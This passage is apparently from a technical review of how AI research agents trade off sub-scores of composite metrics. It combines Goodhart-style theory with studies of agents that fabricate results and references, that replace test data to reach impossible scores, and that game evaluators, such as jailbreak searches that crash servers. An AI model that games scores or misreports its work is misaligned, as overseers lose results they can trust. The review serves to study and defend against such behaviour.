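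A second theorem gives the conditions under which overall value, or utility, eventually falls below any chosen level u. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The feasible states with a utility of at least u must also form a compact set, which means roughly that pushing the world far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest score in the set. Trading an omitted attribute for an included one, as before, raises the score further, so the highest scores lie outside the set.

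Their example is a system that recommends online content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. If the system raises revenue and engagement evenly, utility climbs to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. If it continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two fall to 0, utility drops to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

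The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0. It is even more limited in the example with Q, where robustness stops falling at 0.36, when accuracy reaches 1.00. The theorems assume that an optimiser can always trade more of an omitted attribute for an included one, but it cannot do so once the included sub-score reaches its maximum. Robustness could still fall further if another edit lets the search trade it for reproducibility.

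Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the harm. If the system must keep every omitted attribute constant, a rise in a suitably chosen score is also a rise in utility. Alternatively, people can change the score as the work proceeds, so that at each stage it contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources. In the example, sensitivity is proportional to 1/sᵢ, so revenue and engagement are the right choice until they reach 5. This method is guaranteed to work only if the changes are small and the system wastes no resources. It also requires someone to know how much the omitted attributes matter, which may be hard if nobody thought to measure them.

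### How agents and their capabilities change the result

An AI agent may have learned to care about a task beyond its score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, include this in a version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. An agent divides a limited budget of effort among several qualities with true weights wᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 states how far the score, rather than the true goal, drives its behaviour. If rᵢ is a quality's weight in the score, the agent acts as if the weight were

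λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

For an omitted quality, rᵢ is zero and only the second term remains. Wang and Huang divide the behavioural weight by the true weight wᵢ to get a distortion index. The index is lowest for omitted qualities, and they prove that these get less effort than they should. The proof assumes that effort has diminishing returns, so the agent equalises the weighted gain from the last unit of effort spent on each quality. Lowering one weight relative to all the others therefore moves effort away from that quality.

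Suppose accuracy, robustness and reproducibility are equally valuable, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The score is half accuracy and half reproducibility, and the agent gives weight λ to the score and 1 − λ to the average of all three qualities. At λ = 0, the agent spends a third of its effort on each quality, so there is no distortion. At λ = 0.5, it spends 46% each on accuracy and reproducibility and 7% on robustness. At λ = 1, it spends nothing on robustness. If effort on accuracy also improved robustness, robustness would suffer less, but some distortion would remain.

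Wang and Huang also argue that evaluations miss more qualities as agents get more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. If half of all pairs add a quality worth checking, there are 45 qualities to check with 12 tools and 430 with 40. An evaluator with three tests per tool would cover 80% of them with 12 tools and 28% with 40. This could matter for research agents that combine search, code and laboratory equipment, but the calculation counts all qualities equally. If most interactions are unimportant, low coverage does little damage.

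Even a score that omits nothing can become harmful if it is slightly inaccurate and the optimiser is powerful enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophic results unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it.

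These conditions describe complex environments with a vast range of possible outcomes, so the result does not transfer directly to a benchmark with a fixed set of tests. But Marklund and colleagues also prove that, with the right limit on capability, optimising a flawed objective can produce valuable outcomes. The recommender example is similar, since stopping at 5 would have given the best result possible with any score.

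### When the trade-off rate is wrong

A builder can correct a wrong rate by changing the weights if the score includes every important measure and each measure can rise only when the quality it measures improves. Suppose the team values robustness twice as much as accuracy. It should then reject the edit, because the 0.05 gain in accuracy doesn't make up for the 0.03 loss in robustness. With weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, each edit lowers the composite by 0.0025, so the search stays at Q.

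The correct weights do not depend on how hard each measure is to improve. If robustness is hard to improve and the weights reflect what the team wants, it is reasonable for the search to use its budget on accuracy. A builder who raises the weight of robustness just because the search has improved it little may give up more accuracy than the added robustness is worth.

In this example, a weighted sum can only accept all the edits or none. If accuracy and reproducibility have equal weights, the search keeps all eight edits when robustness has a weight below 0.455, and none when it has more. No weights will make it stop after two edits, with accuracy at 0.70 and robustness at 0.54, even if the team prefers that balance. A geometric mean can stop there if robustness has about 1.29 times the weight of accuracy. If the trade-off rate should change with the level of the sub-scores, the team therefore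 needs a different aggregation rule as well as different weights.

A builder can use the distortion index to look for wrong rates, but should compare the values with one another, because a quality with an index above 1 can still get too little effort if another quality's index is higher. With equal true weights, square-root returns and indices of 2, 1.1 and 0.5, the shares of effort are 73%, 22% and 5%, so the quality with an index of 1.1 gets less than its ideal third. Wang and Huang state that, if effort is equally productive everywhere, a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1, but this is not true in general.

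### When a sub-score can rise without the quality

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, determine when a grading rule can make studying a better choice for students than cheating. In their example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both, cheating on the test raises only the test score, and copying homework answers raises only the homework score. The student has a fixed amount of effort and wants the highest grade.

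Suppose an hour of cheating adds 1 point to the test, an hour of copying adds 1 point to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 0.6 to each. If the test and the homework have equal weights, an hour of studying adds 0.6 to the grade and an hour of either shortcut adds 0.5, so the student studies. If the test has a weight of 0.7, cheating adds 0.7, so the student cheats. Studying adds the most when the test's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6.

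If an hour of studying adds only 0.4 to each score, no weights will make studying the best choice. Half an hour of cheating plus half an hour of copying adds 0.5 to each score, which beats studying on both. The geometric mean, the minimum and any other rule under which higher scores never lower the grade would fail too.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighted sum of the measures will reward the wanted effort unless the agent can replace that effort with other effort that gives better measurements. They also give an efficient way to calculate the weights. More complicated rules therefore achieve nothing extra in their model, which assumes diminishing returns to effort and a single agent that optimises perfectly. According to *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), later work found that non-linear rules can do more than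 weighted sums when agents differ in how their effort affects the measures.

The same source describes a version with several rounds, in which only real improvements last, not the effects of gaming. This lets an evaluator encourage a wider range of good behaviour. Research loops often lack this advantage because edits that only suit the test set stay in the code along with sound ones.

A research score should combine measures that a real improvement raises together but a shortcut raises only one at a time. For accuracy, two test sets from different sources may work, but two from the same source probably won't, since one shortcut could raise both. One scoring function used by Zhang and colleagues ranked a barely tested puzzle solver second because a simple curve fitted its results on small puzzles almost perfectly. When they combined 42 scoring functions, including some that rewarded solving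 larger puzzles, the solver ranked 172nd among 414 designs.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse false gains statistically. They write the score M as the true quality G plus an error ξ, and calculate the average quality of results whose score exceeds a high threshold m. If G and ξ follow a joint normal distribution with means of zero, and G varies more than ξ, this average is approximately

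m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the quality, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, each extra point of score comes with about two-thirds of a point of quality. Optimisation still improves quality, but the score becomes almost useless for ranking the very best results.

The formula also covers a case that their theorem excludes. If b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so quality falls as the score rises. Here the error varies more than the quality and tends to be large when the quality is low. One would expect this pattern if false gains are easy to make and displace real ones.

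Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with a heavy-tailed error, where extreme values are much more common and the largest errors again tend to occur when quality is low. Average quality then falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts average quality to a quarter. They suggest that combining several proxies could make a score more reliable, but they do not test this. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result implies that the benefit would depend on whether the proxies share shortcuts.

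### Balanced results that weighted sums miss

Weights can also fail when every measure is sound and nothing is missing. Take only accuracy and robustness, with P at (0.95, 0.20), Q at (0.60, 0.60) and R at (0.40, 0.80). If w is the weight for accuracy and 1 − w the weight for robustness, Q comes first when w is between 0.500 and 0.533. Now lower Q's robustness to 0.55. The weighted sums become

- P: 0.20 + 0.75w
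- Q: 0.55 + 0.05w
- R: 0.80 − 0.40w

Q beats P only if w is below 0.500 and beats R only if w is above 0.556, so no weight puts Q first. As w rises, the top-scoring method changes from R to P at about 0.522, where both score 0.591 and Q scores 0.576. Yet neither P nor R is better than Q on both measures, and a team that wants a balanced method could reasonably prefer Q.

On a graph of accuracy against robustness, results with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Choosing the highest sum amounts to moving this line outwards until it touches the last available result. The line from P to R passes through a robustness of 0.582 at an accuracy of 0.60, and the new Q lies just inside it. Whatever the weights, the moving line therefore touches P or R after it has passed Q. The mathematicians Indraneel Das and John Dennis analysed this limitation of weighted sums in 1997. They also showed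 that evenly spaced weights need not produce evenly spaced results, so trying many weights can yield a cluster of similar results and leave large gaps elsewhere.

Missing Q matters if the team needs a single method for all its applications. If it could use different methods for different applications, it could use P for 36% of them and R for the rest. That would give an average accuracy of 0.60 and robustness of 0.58, slightly better than Q.

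Rules with curved lines of equal score can select Q. With equal weights, the geometric mean gives Q 0.574, R 0.566 and P 0.436. A builder can also divide each sub-score by a target level and use the lowest ratio as the score. With targets of 0.60 and 0.55, Q scores 1.00, R 0.67 and P 0.36. If all sub-scores are positive, this rule can, with suitable targets, select any result that no other result matches or beats on every measure. The builder must know roughly which balance to aim for, whereas a search that keeps a Pareto front would retain Q without any target.

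## What research agents did when given a score to raise

The models in the previous section describe when an optimiser will trade one quality for another. Experiments with AI research agents give some idea of how often this happens, but few use a composite score, and only two of the studies below do. Scientist World grades agents on a weighted sum of many metrics, and a Google DeepMind search for classifiers used the largest of several weighted error rates as its score. The other studies give agents one metric per task or examine their finished papers. They can show whether a gain was real, but not how an agent trades a composite's sub-scores against one another.

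### Gains on hidden data

Scientist World divides the evaluation of each task into a visible and a hidden part. An agent can test its method on the visible part any number of times. Once the agent declares the work finished, the evaluator locks the method and runs it on the hidden part. Lu and colleagues gave 16 models the same ten tasks, with a budget of 30 GPU-hours per attempt. Each task had two versions, one in which the agent started from the paper's method and one in which it had to devise a method without seeing the paper's. Lu and colleagues calculated the composite score (the FNI, where 0 means as good as the paper's method) on the visible and hidden parts separately.

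| | Starting from the paper's method | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that beat the paper's method on the hidden part | 84% | 74% |
| Rank correlation between visible and hidden scores | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Attempts that gained on the visible part but lost on the hidden part | 8% | 5% |

Most gains were therefore real, at least on data similar to the visible data. The task rules probably helped by blocking some easy ways to raise the score. In an image-classification task, for example, the number of parameters must stay within 5% of the reference model's, so an agent cannot raise accuracy by using a much larger model.

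The correlations are less reassuring for a search, which has to choose between methods. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution, the attempt with the higher visible score would also have the higher hidden score in about 70% of pairs at a correlation of 0.57 and 75% at 0.69, compared with 50% by chance. A search that keeps the method with the best visible score can therefore end up with one that beats the paper but is worse than a method it discarded.

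The 8% and 5% may also understate how many gains would fail in use, because the hidden part can closely resemble the visible one. In the image-classification task, the AI agent that built the evaluation assigned the images of each class alternately to the visible and hidden parts. It noted that holding back whole classes would have been a harder test. When He and colleagues used different texts and tasks as held-out measures, the gains inside the loop were at least twice as large as the gains on those measures.

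Lu and colleagues compare the two parts by their composite scores, which don't show substitution between metrics. If a method gains accuracy and loses robustness on both parts, its composite may still rise on both, and the change would then count as a gain that generalises. Detecting this would require the results for each metric.

Lu and colleagues also used measured results to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to propose research ideas. They first trained it on 1,000 examples from earlier attempts, then rewarded it based on the scores of 1,500 ideas that agents had already tested. For about half of these ideas, the reward was the hidden score. For the rest, it was the hidden score minus the gap between the visible and hidden scores. Under the second rule, an idea that scored 150 on the visible part and 100 on the hidden part would get a reward of 50, while one that scored 95 and 90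 would get 85.

GPT-5.6 Sol tested the result by carrying out one idea from each stage of training for each of ten papers not used in training. The median hidden score rose from 41 before training to 84 after the examples and 106 after the rewards. The mean rose from about 51 to 63 and then 90. This suggests that a model can learn something general from a composite based on hidden results, though ten ideas per stage is a small sample and the scores varied more after training than before.

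Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (2026) follows agents for 24 hours on 29 machine-learning tasks. Each task has a single metric, such as accuracy or speed, which the benchmark rescales so that a strong reference solution typically gets 0.5. An agent can submit as many solutions as it likes and sees a validation score after each one. Whenever a submission sets a new best validation score, the evaluator also runs it on a hidden test. An agent's result is its average hidden score over time:

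AUARC = Σ rᵢΔtᵢ / T

Here rᵢ is the hidden score of the leading submission during an interval of length Δtᵢ, and T is the total time. An agent that holds a score of 0.3 for 6 hours and 0.6 for the remaining 18 gets 0.525.

Agents often kept improving for most of the day. About 79% of Muse Spark 1.3's runs, the highest share of any model, still improved after the twelfth hour. The correlation between a model's average number of submissions and its hidden result was −0.26, so models that made more submissions did not do better.

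Some of the progress also came from ideas that another run could reuse. Bespoke Labs condensed what agents had learned on 22 of the tasks into one-sentence hints and gave them to Claude Opus 5 for a short run. Its hidden score was 0.547, compared with 0.441 without the hints and 0.592 after a full-length run. Muse Spark 1.3 gained less, rising from 0.403 to 0.447.

A new best validation score did not always mean a better hidden score. In a task on faster text generation, Claude Fable 5.1 at one point raised its validation score while its hidden score fell. For each model, Bespoke Labs reports the gap between the time-averaged validation and hidden scores, relative to the larger of the two. It cautions that a gap alone does not prove overfitting, because the hidden data might be harder. Overfitting that starts late may also barely change the gap. If a method's hidden score drops by 0.24 with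 an hour left, its AUARC falls by only 0.01.

### Memorised data or noisy selection

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, investigated where such gaps come from. AIRA2 is a research agent from Meta that evolves programs for data-science competitions, each scored on a single metric, with up to eight AI workers running experiments in parallel. Earlier studies had found that such agents' results got worse in long runs, and attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected the evaluation instead, because the agents in those studies split the data themselves and reported their own scores.

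Scoring programs on separate splits makes them harder to compare. Suppose the choice of split shifts every program's accuracy by about 1 percentage point (one standard deviation), and luck specific to each program adds another 0.3. The difference between two equally good programs' scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points if they run on different splits, but only about 0.4 points if they run on the same split, because the shared shift cancels out. A search that compares hundreds of programs on different splits will therefore tend to select programs that got easy splits.

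AIRA2 splits the available data once, using 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final program. A separate evaluator calculates the scores, and the agents never see the answers for the last two parts. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the system on 30 competitions, three times each, with and without this procedure. The table gives the average percentile rank, the percentage of other competitors the agent's program beat on the real test data.

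| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| By the agents themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The fixed evaluation was ahead by 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72. (The paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4, which do not match its table.) This advantage is clear, given standard errors of about 4 points. The agents stopped improving, but the fall from 56.8 to 56.3 is far too small to show that they got worse.

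To test for memorised data, Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared choosing the final program by its score on the data that had guided the search with choosing it by its score on the untouched 10%. Programs chosen the first way kept improving on the real test as the search went on, whereas they should have got worse if the search had fitted them too closely to its data. The two methods also gave almost the same results. The researchers conclude that the gap in earlier systems came from noisy and inconsistent evaluation, not from memorised data. Even with the new procedure, the chosen programs remained about 4 points below the best ones AIRA2 had found.

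"Noise" here covers several faults. One was a bug in an agent's own evaluation code that produced perfect validation scores on any split, so a fixed split alone would not have prevented it. The new procedure introduced fixed splits and an outside evaluator together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also expect that real overfitting could become a problem when agents have more computing power.

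### Choosing what to report

An agent that writes up its own results can also look successful by reporting only its best measure. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested for this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a research task from first idea to finished paper. They asked the systems to develop programs that learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes, an invented task that the underlying models could not have seen in training.

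The systems received two equally valid metrics. Shape-weighted accuracy is

Σ cᵢaᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where cᵢ is the number of different shapes in sequence i, and aᵢ is 1 if the program classifies the sequence correctly and 0 if not. Colour-weighted accuracy is the same with colours. Luo and colleagues then damaged one metric by giving wrong labels to 30% of the test sequences with the most shapes or the most colours. With the shape metric damaged, a simple baseline program scored 68.0% for shapes and 71.5% for colours. With the colour metric damaged, it scored 66.6% for shapes and 61.6% for colours. A system that wanted to look good would report only the undamaged metric.

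They also varied which metric the instructions listed first and ran each combination ten times. The table shows how many runs reported each choice.

| System | Listed first | Damaged | Shape only | Colour only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Shape | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Colour | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Shape | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
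| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Colour | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Shape | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Colour | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Shape | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Colour | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric, even in the ten runs where it was the worse one. The closest it came to selective reporting was leaving out a damaged colour metric that the instructions had listed first. This happened in three runs out of ten, compared with none when the shape metric was damaged, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21, Fisher's exact test). The AI Scientist v2 reported a single metric only twice, and both times it was the damaged one.

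This null result is weaker evidence than it looks, at least for Agent Laboratory. In the runs with the shape metric listed first, it chose its metric while planning, before it had any results to be selective about. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs and instead used others, such as the training loss or measures it invented. A composite score that renormalised its weights over the reported metrics would reward such omissions.

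Luo and colleagues found a bias in how both systems choose between their own experiments. Each system uses a language model as a reward function to pick the most promising candidate. For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues collected five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test results and left everything else unchanged. A reward function that ignored test data would have made the same choices as before.

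| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 choices. The reward functions clearly used the test results, so the final test score was no longer a held-out measure. The three results usually agree in real projects, so the experiment shows what information the reward functions use but not how much using the test results inflates published scores.

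Another test by Luo and colleagues gives a rate of false results. They randomly gave 20% or 30% of the test data wrong labels, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. Agent Laboratory exceeded that limit in 1 of 20 runs, and The AI Scientist v2 did so in 5 of 20, scoring 100% in three of them. The systems had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data of their own, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. Neither system had trained on the test data. Both systems date from 2025 and used older models, so the rate may differ today.

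The AI Scientist v2 also tended to choose easier data sets. When it picked from 20 data sets without seeing earlier results, 18% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the instructions included the best known score for each data set, the share rose to 47%. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four data sets on the list.

### Good reviews for weak experiments

An AI reviewer's mark for a whole paper can also serve as a score. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such a mark misses. In its test environment, ResearchArena, three coding agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 papers in all. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the paper, marked each one on the 0–10 scale of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The three agents then reviewed all the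 papers with access to the code and logs, and two of the study's human authors checked each paper against its files.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average mark with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or settings that do not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
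| Too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned work missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

When the reviewer saw only the paper, Claude Code's work scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR, which the same reviewer gave 5.42. When the reviewer also saw the code and logs, Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 to 0.09. Zhang and colleagues group the faults into three failure modes: fabricated results, underpowered experiments, and mismatches between what the agent planned and what it did. Codex rarely made anything up, but often ran only a small pilot study. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, spent the least time on them, and sometimes reported comparisons it had never run.

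About 44 of the 117 papers (38%) contained results or settings that did not match the files, and half had too few experiments. Zhang and colleagues judged that no paper reached the standard of a leading conference. Codex did no better with more powerful hardware. Its average mark with code and logs was 4.51 in the main experiment and 4.26 when it repeated eight of the topics on faster processors.

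The drop in marks is harder to interpret than the faults. The reviewers with access to the files were different systems with different instructions, so some may have been stricter. Nobody reviewed the human papers with their code and logs, and their marks might have fallen too. The paper-only reviewer was also poor at recognising good human papers. It gave accepted submissions only 0.25 points more than rejected ones, whereas human reviewers gave them 1.52 more.

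The paper-only reviewer scored Codex's papers 0.61 points higher on topics that need graphics processors, such as computer vision, than on topics that do not. Reviewers with the files scored them 0.03 lower. Kimi Code's papers on these topics scored 0.20 higher with the paper-only reviewer and 0.50 lower with the reviewers who had the files. Zhang and colleagues suggest that polished papers are easier to write in well-established fields such as computer vision, while experiments on graphics processors are harder to run correctly.

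The paper-only reviewer marked finished papers and did not steer the agents, so these faults arose without any pressure to raise its mark. A search that used the mark as its score would probably make them worse, because polishing a paper takes less work than running more experiments. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment called BadScientist, in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers under the most successful form of attack. It also cites a study in which rewording papers without changing their content was enough to change AI reviewers' marks.

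According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), a reviewer who sees only the text cannot tell if all the ablation studies, which test a method with parts removed, are invented. Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help by asking an AI auditor to detect four kinds of flaw, including data leakage and misuse of metrics, in sets of projects where half had the flaw. The auditor was correct 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, barely better than chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. *Winning Reviews* reports 53.7% and 81.5% for the same comparison.

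An audit like this is not accurate enough to decide which projects pass. Given the logs and code, the auditor flagged 78% of the flawed projects but also 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of the flagged projects would be flawed. Luo and colleagues inserted some of the flaws by hand, and those may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

An AI judge that reads the full record can agree closely with measured results. Lu and colleagues had such a judge rate each Scientist World attempt on five qualities without seeing its score. Across models, the ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured scores. But two of the qualities were whether the idea had worked and how much it had changed the metric, so the judge was partly rating the same results that the scores measured.

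### Measures outside the score

The most detailed evidence on a search steered by a composite comes from Google DeepMind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Their probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve started from an existing design and tested about 2,500 variations. The score to be lowered was the largest of five weighted error rates:

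- 200 × false alarms on ordinary requests
- 40 × false alarms on very long harmless prompts
- 6.7 × false alarms on harmless security questions
- 4 × missed attacks in short prompts
- 4 × missed attacks in very long prompts

(The main text of the paper lists false alarms on long prompts among the data left out of the score, but its appendix gives them the weight of 40.)

With these weights, a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary requests counts as much as missing 50% of attacks. Taking the largest weighted error is equivalent to taking the lowest sub-score, so only that error affects the score at any time.

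The table gives test results for the starting design, a design from early in the search and one from the end. The last column is for a probe that the researchers designed by hand and selected for further experiments. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Test | In the search's score | Start | Early | End | Hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary requests | Yes | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
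| False alarms, very long prompts | Yes | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| False alarms, security questions | Yes | 10.1 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | Yes | 10.0 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | Yes | 87.9 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | No | 2.4 | 42.3 | 11.3 | 2.4 |
| Missed attacks, new jailbreaks | No | 43.4 | 28.1 | 27.6 | 42.5 |
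| Weighted average error | – | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The search did find better probes. The weighted average in the last row, which uses a different formula from the search's score, fell from 3.5% to 2.5%. The researchers estimate that this closed about half the gap between the starting design and the best possible probe. Most of the improvement came from attacks in very long prompts, where the starting design missed 88%. The search's score had already used some long prompts, so this was not a fully independent test.

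The search's score did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past safeguards. The early design missed 42% of known jailbreaks, while the starting design missed 2%. This looks like the loss the theory predicts for a measure left out of the score. A stricter alarm threshold is unlikely to be the main cause, because the share of short attacks that the probe missed hardly changed.

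Both evolved designs did better than the starting design on new jailbreaks that Gemini had written for the test. In this case, a change that helped with the measured errors also helped with one the score left out, much as one task can help another in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

The final design and the hand-designed probe have almost the same weighted average but different weaknesses. The final design missed almost five times as many known jailbreaks as the hand-designed probe, which missed about one and a half times as many new ones as the final design. These figures have no error bars, and each comes from a single trained probe, chosen from 100 by its validation error. Differences of a few points may be chance, though a rise from 2% to 42% is less likely to be.

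The aggregation rule also affects which evolved design looks better. The search's own formula, applied to the test results, gives 3.52 for the starting design, 0.54 for the early one and 0.69 for the final one, where false alarms on long prompts have become the largest term. Lower scores are better, so the early design is ahead under this formula, but the final design is ahead under the weighted average. The comparison is only approximate, because the researchers had since retrained the probes on other data and reset their thresholds.

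Kramár and colleagues report that the evolved probes improved less on test data than the search's score had suggested. They attribute this to random variation in training. The same design gives a different probe with each random seed, which sets the probe's starting values, so a search that trains each design only once will keep some that were merely lucky. They think a large early improvement in the search's score was partly luck. To reduce this effect, they trained each design with several seeds before scoring it. Averaging over four seeds, for example, halves the random error but takes four times as much training.

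A separate search, which used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for writing jailbreaks, exposed a cruder fault in the evaluator. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, and the search found extremely long prompts that could crash the servers. Counting a missing response as a failure largely solved the problem. Running more seeds would not have helped, because the crash raised the score every time.

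Kramár and colleagues now recommend starting with a short search and tracking measures that the search does not optimise. If these lag behind the score, the researchers look for the reason and correct the evaluation before starting a longer search. For the early design in the table, this check would have revealed the missed jailbreaks, which could not affect the search's score.

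## Searching with several scores kept apart

The Gemini probe search combined five error rates into one score before it compared any designs. A search can instead keep its sub-scores apart and retain several candidates that are good in different ways. People choose between these candidates at the end, when they can see the available trade-offs, instead of fixing the trade-off rates in advance.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

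One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Methods P, Q and R from the running example are all on the front, because each beats each of the others on at least one measure. Method S, with sub-scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, is not on the front, because Q and R both dominate it.

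Chen, Hwang and Tsai (2009), in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples*, describe the usual way to keep a front up to date. The search stores the current front in an archive and treats each new candidate as follows:

1. If any member of the archive dominates the candidate, the search discards the candidate.
2. Otherwise, the search removes every member that the candidate dominates and adds the candidate.

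If the archive holds P, Q and R, a new method with sub-scores of 0.65, 0.62 and 0.55 replaces only Q.

The earlier edit adds 0.05 to accuracy and takes 0.03 from robustness. A search by weighted sum made it either eight times or not at all. A search with a front keeps Q and all eight edited versions, since none of the nine dominates another. It also keeps balanced results that no weighted sum would select. The front postpones the choice between accuracy and robustness, but someone still has to make it before using one of the methods.

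A Pareto front protects only the measures that the evaluator returns. If the evaluator left out robustness, each edited version would dominate the one before it, and the search would delete Q. A front also does not protect against luck, because a candidate whose accuracy is high by chance stays in the archive until another one matches or beats it.

### Keeping the best program for each metric

AlphaEvolve can also keep the best program for each metric. Its documentation calls this MAP-Elites, after an algorithm that sorts candidates into cells by their characteristics and keeps the best one in each cell. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve searches this way when the evaluator returns several named scores. Its database then also maintains a Pareto front and picks parents for new programs across the different metrics, or directly from the front if the user chooses. The system still reports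 progress using one headline score.

The two kinds of storage keep different programs. P is the best of the three on accuracy and reproducibility, and R is the best on robustness. Q is not the best on any metric, so only the front keeps it. If a search picks a metric at random and uses its best program as the parent, P is the parent two-thirds of the time, R one-third, and Q never. If the search picks half its parents this way and half at random from the front, the shares are 1/2 for P, 1/3 for R and 1/6 for Q.

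Storing the best program for each metric can also preserve a strength that later programs lose. In the Gemini probe search, an early successor missed far more known jailbreaks than the starting design did. A separate score for known jailbreaks would have kept the starting design available as a parent.

### Raising one measure above a floor for another

The constraint method optimises one measure and requires another to meet a threshold. The energy check in the chemistry loop worked this way. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* gives the example of a shop that wants to keep its products in stock as often as possible without exceeding its inventory budget. The evaluator returns the in-stock rate if the inventory is within budget and a large negative number otherwise.

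The table shows what happens when a search starts from Q, tries to raise accuracy, and may repeat the same edit as before.

| Floor for robustness | Edits kept | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.54 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

With a floor of 0.54, the search stops after two edits, and no weighted sum could make it stop there. Repeating the search with different floors traces out the front, as Google Cloud suggests. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of measures. Trying four floors per measure takes four runs for one measure and 64 for three.

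A floor is usually easier to explain than a weight, because a team can often say what level of robustness an application needs. But scoring above the floor earns no reward, so the search will tend to let the score fall to it. A floor with a fixed penalty is also a gate, so it is sensitive to noise near the threshold and doesn't reward progress below it. A penalty that grows with the shortfall does reward that progress, and some methods adjust the penalty's size while the search runs.

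### Measuring a whole front

To judge which of two searches produced the better front, researchers most often use hypervolume, the size of the region that a front dominates, bounded by a reference point. With two scores, this size is an area.

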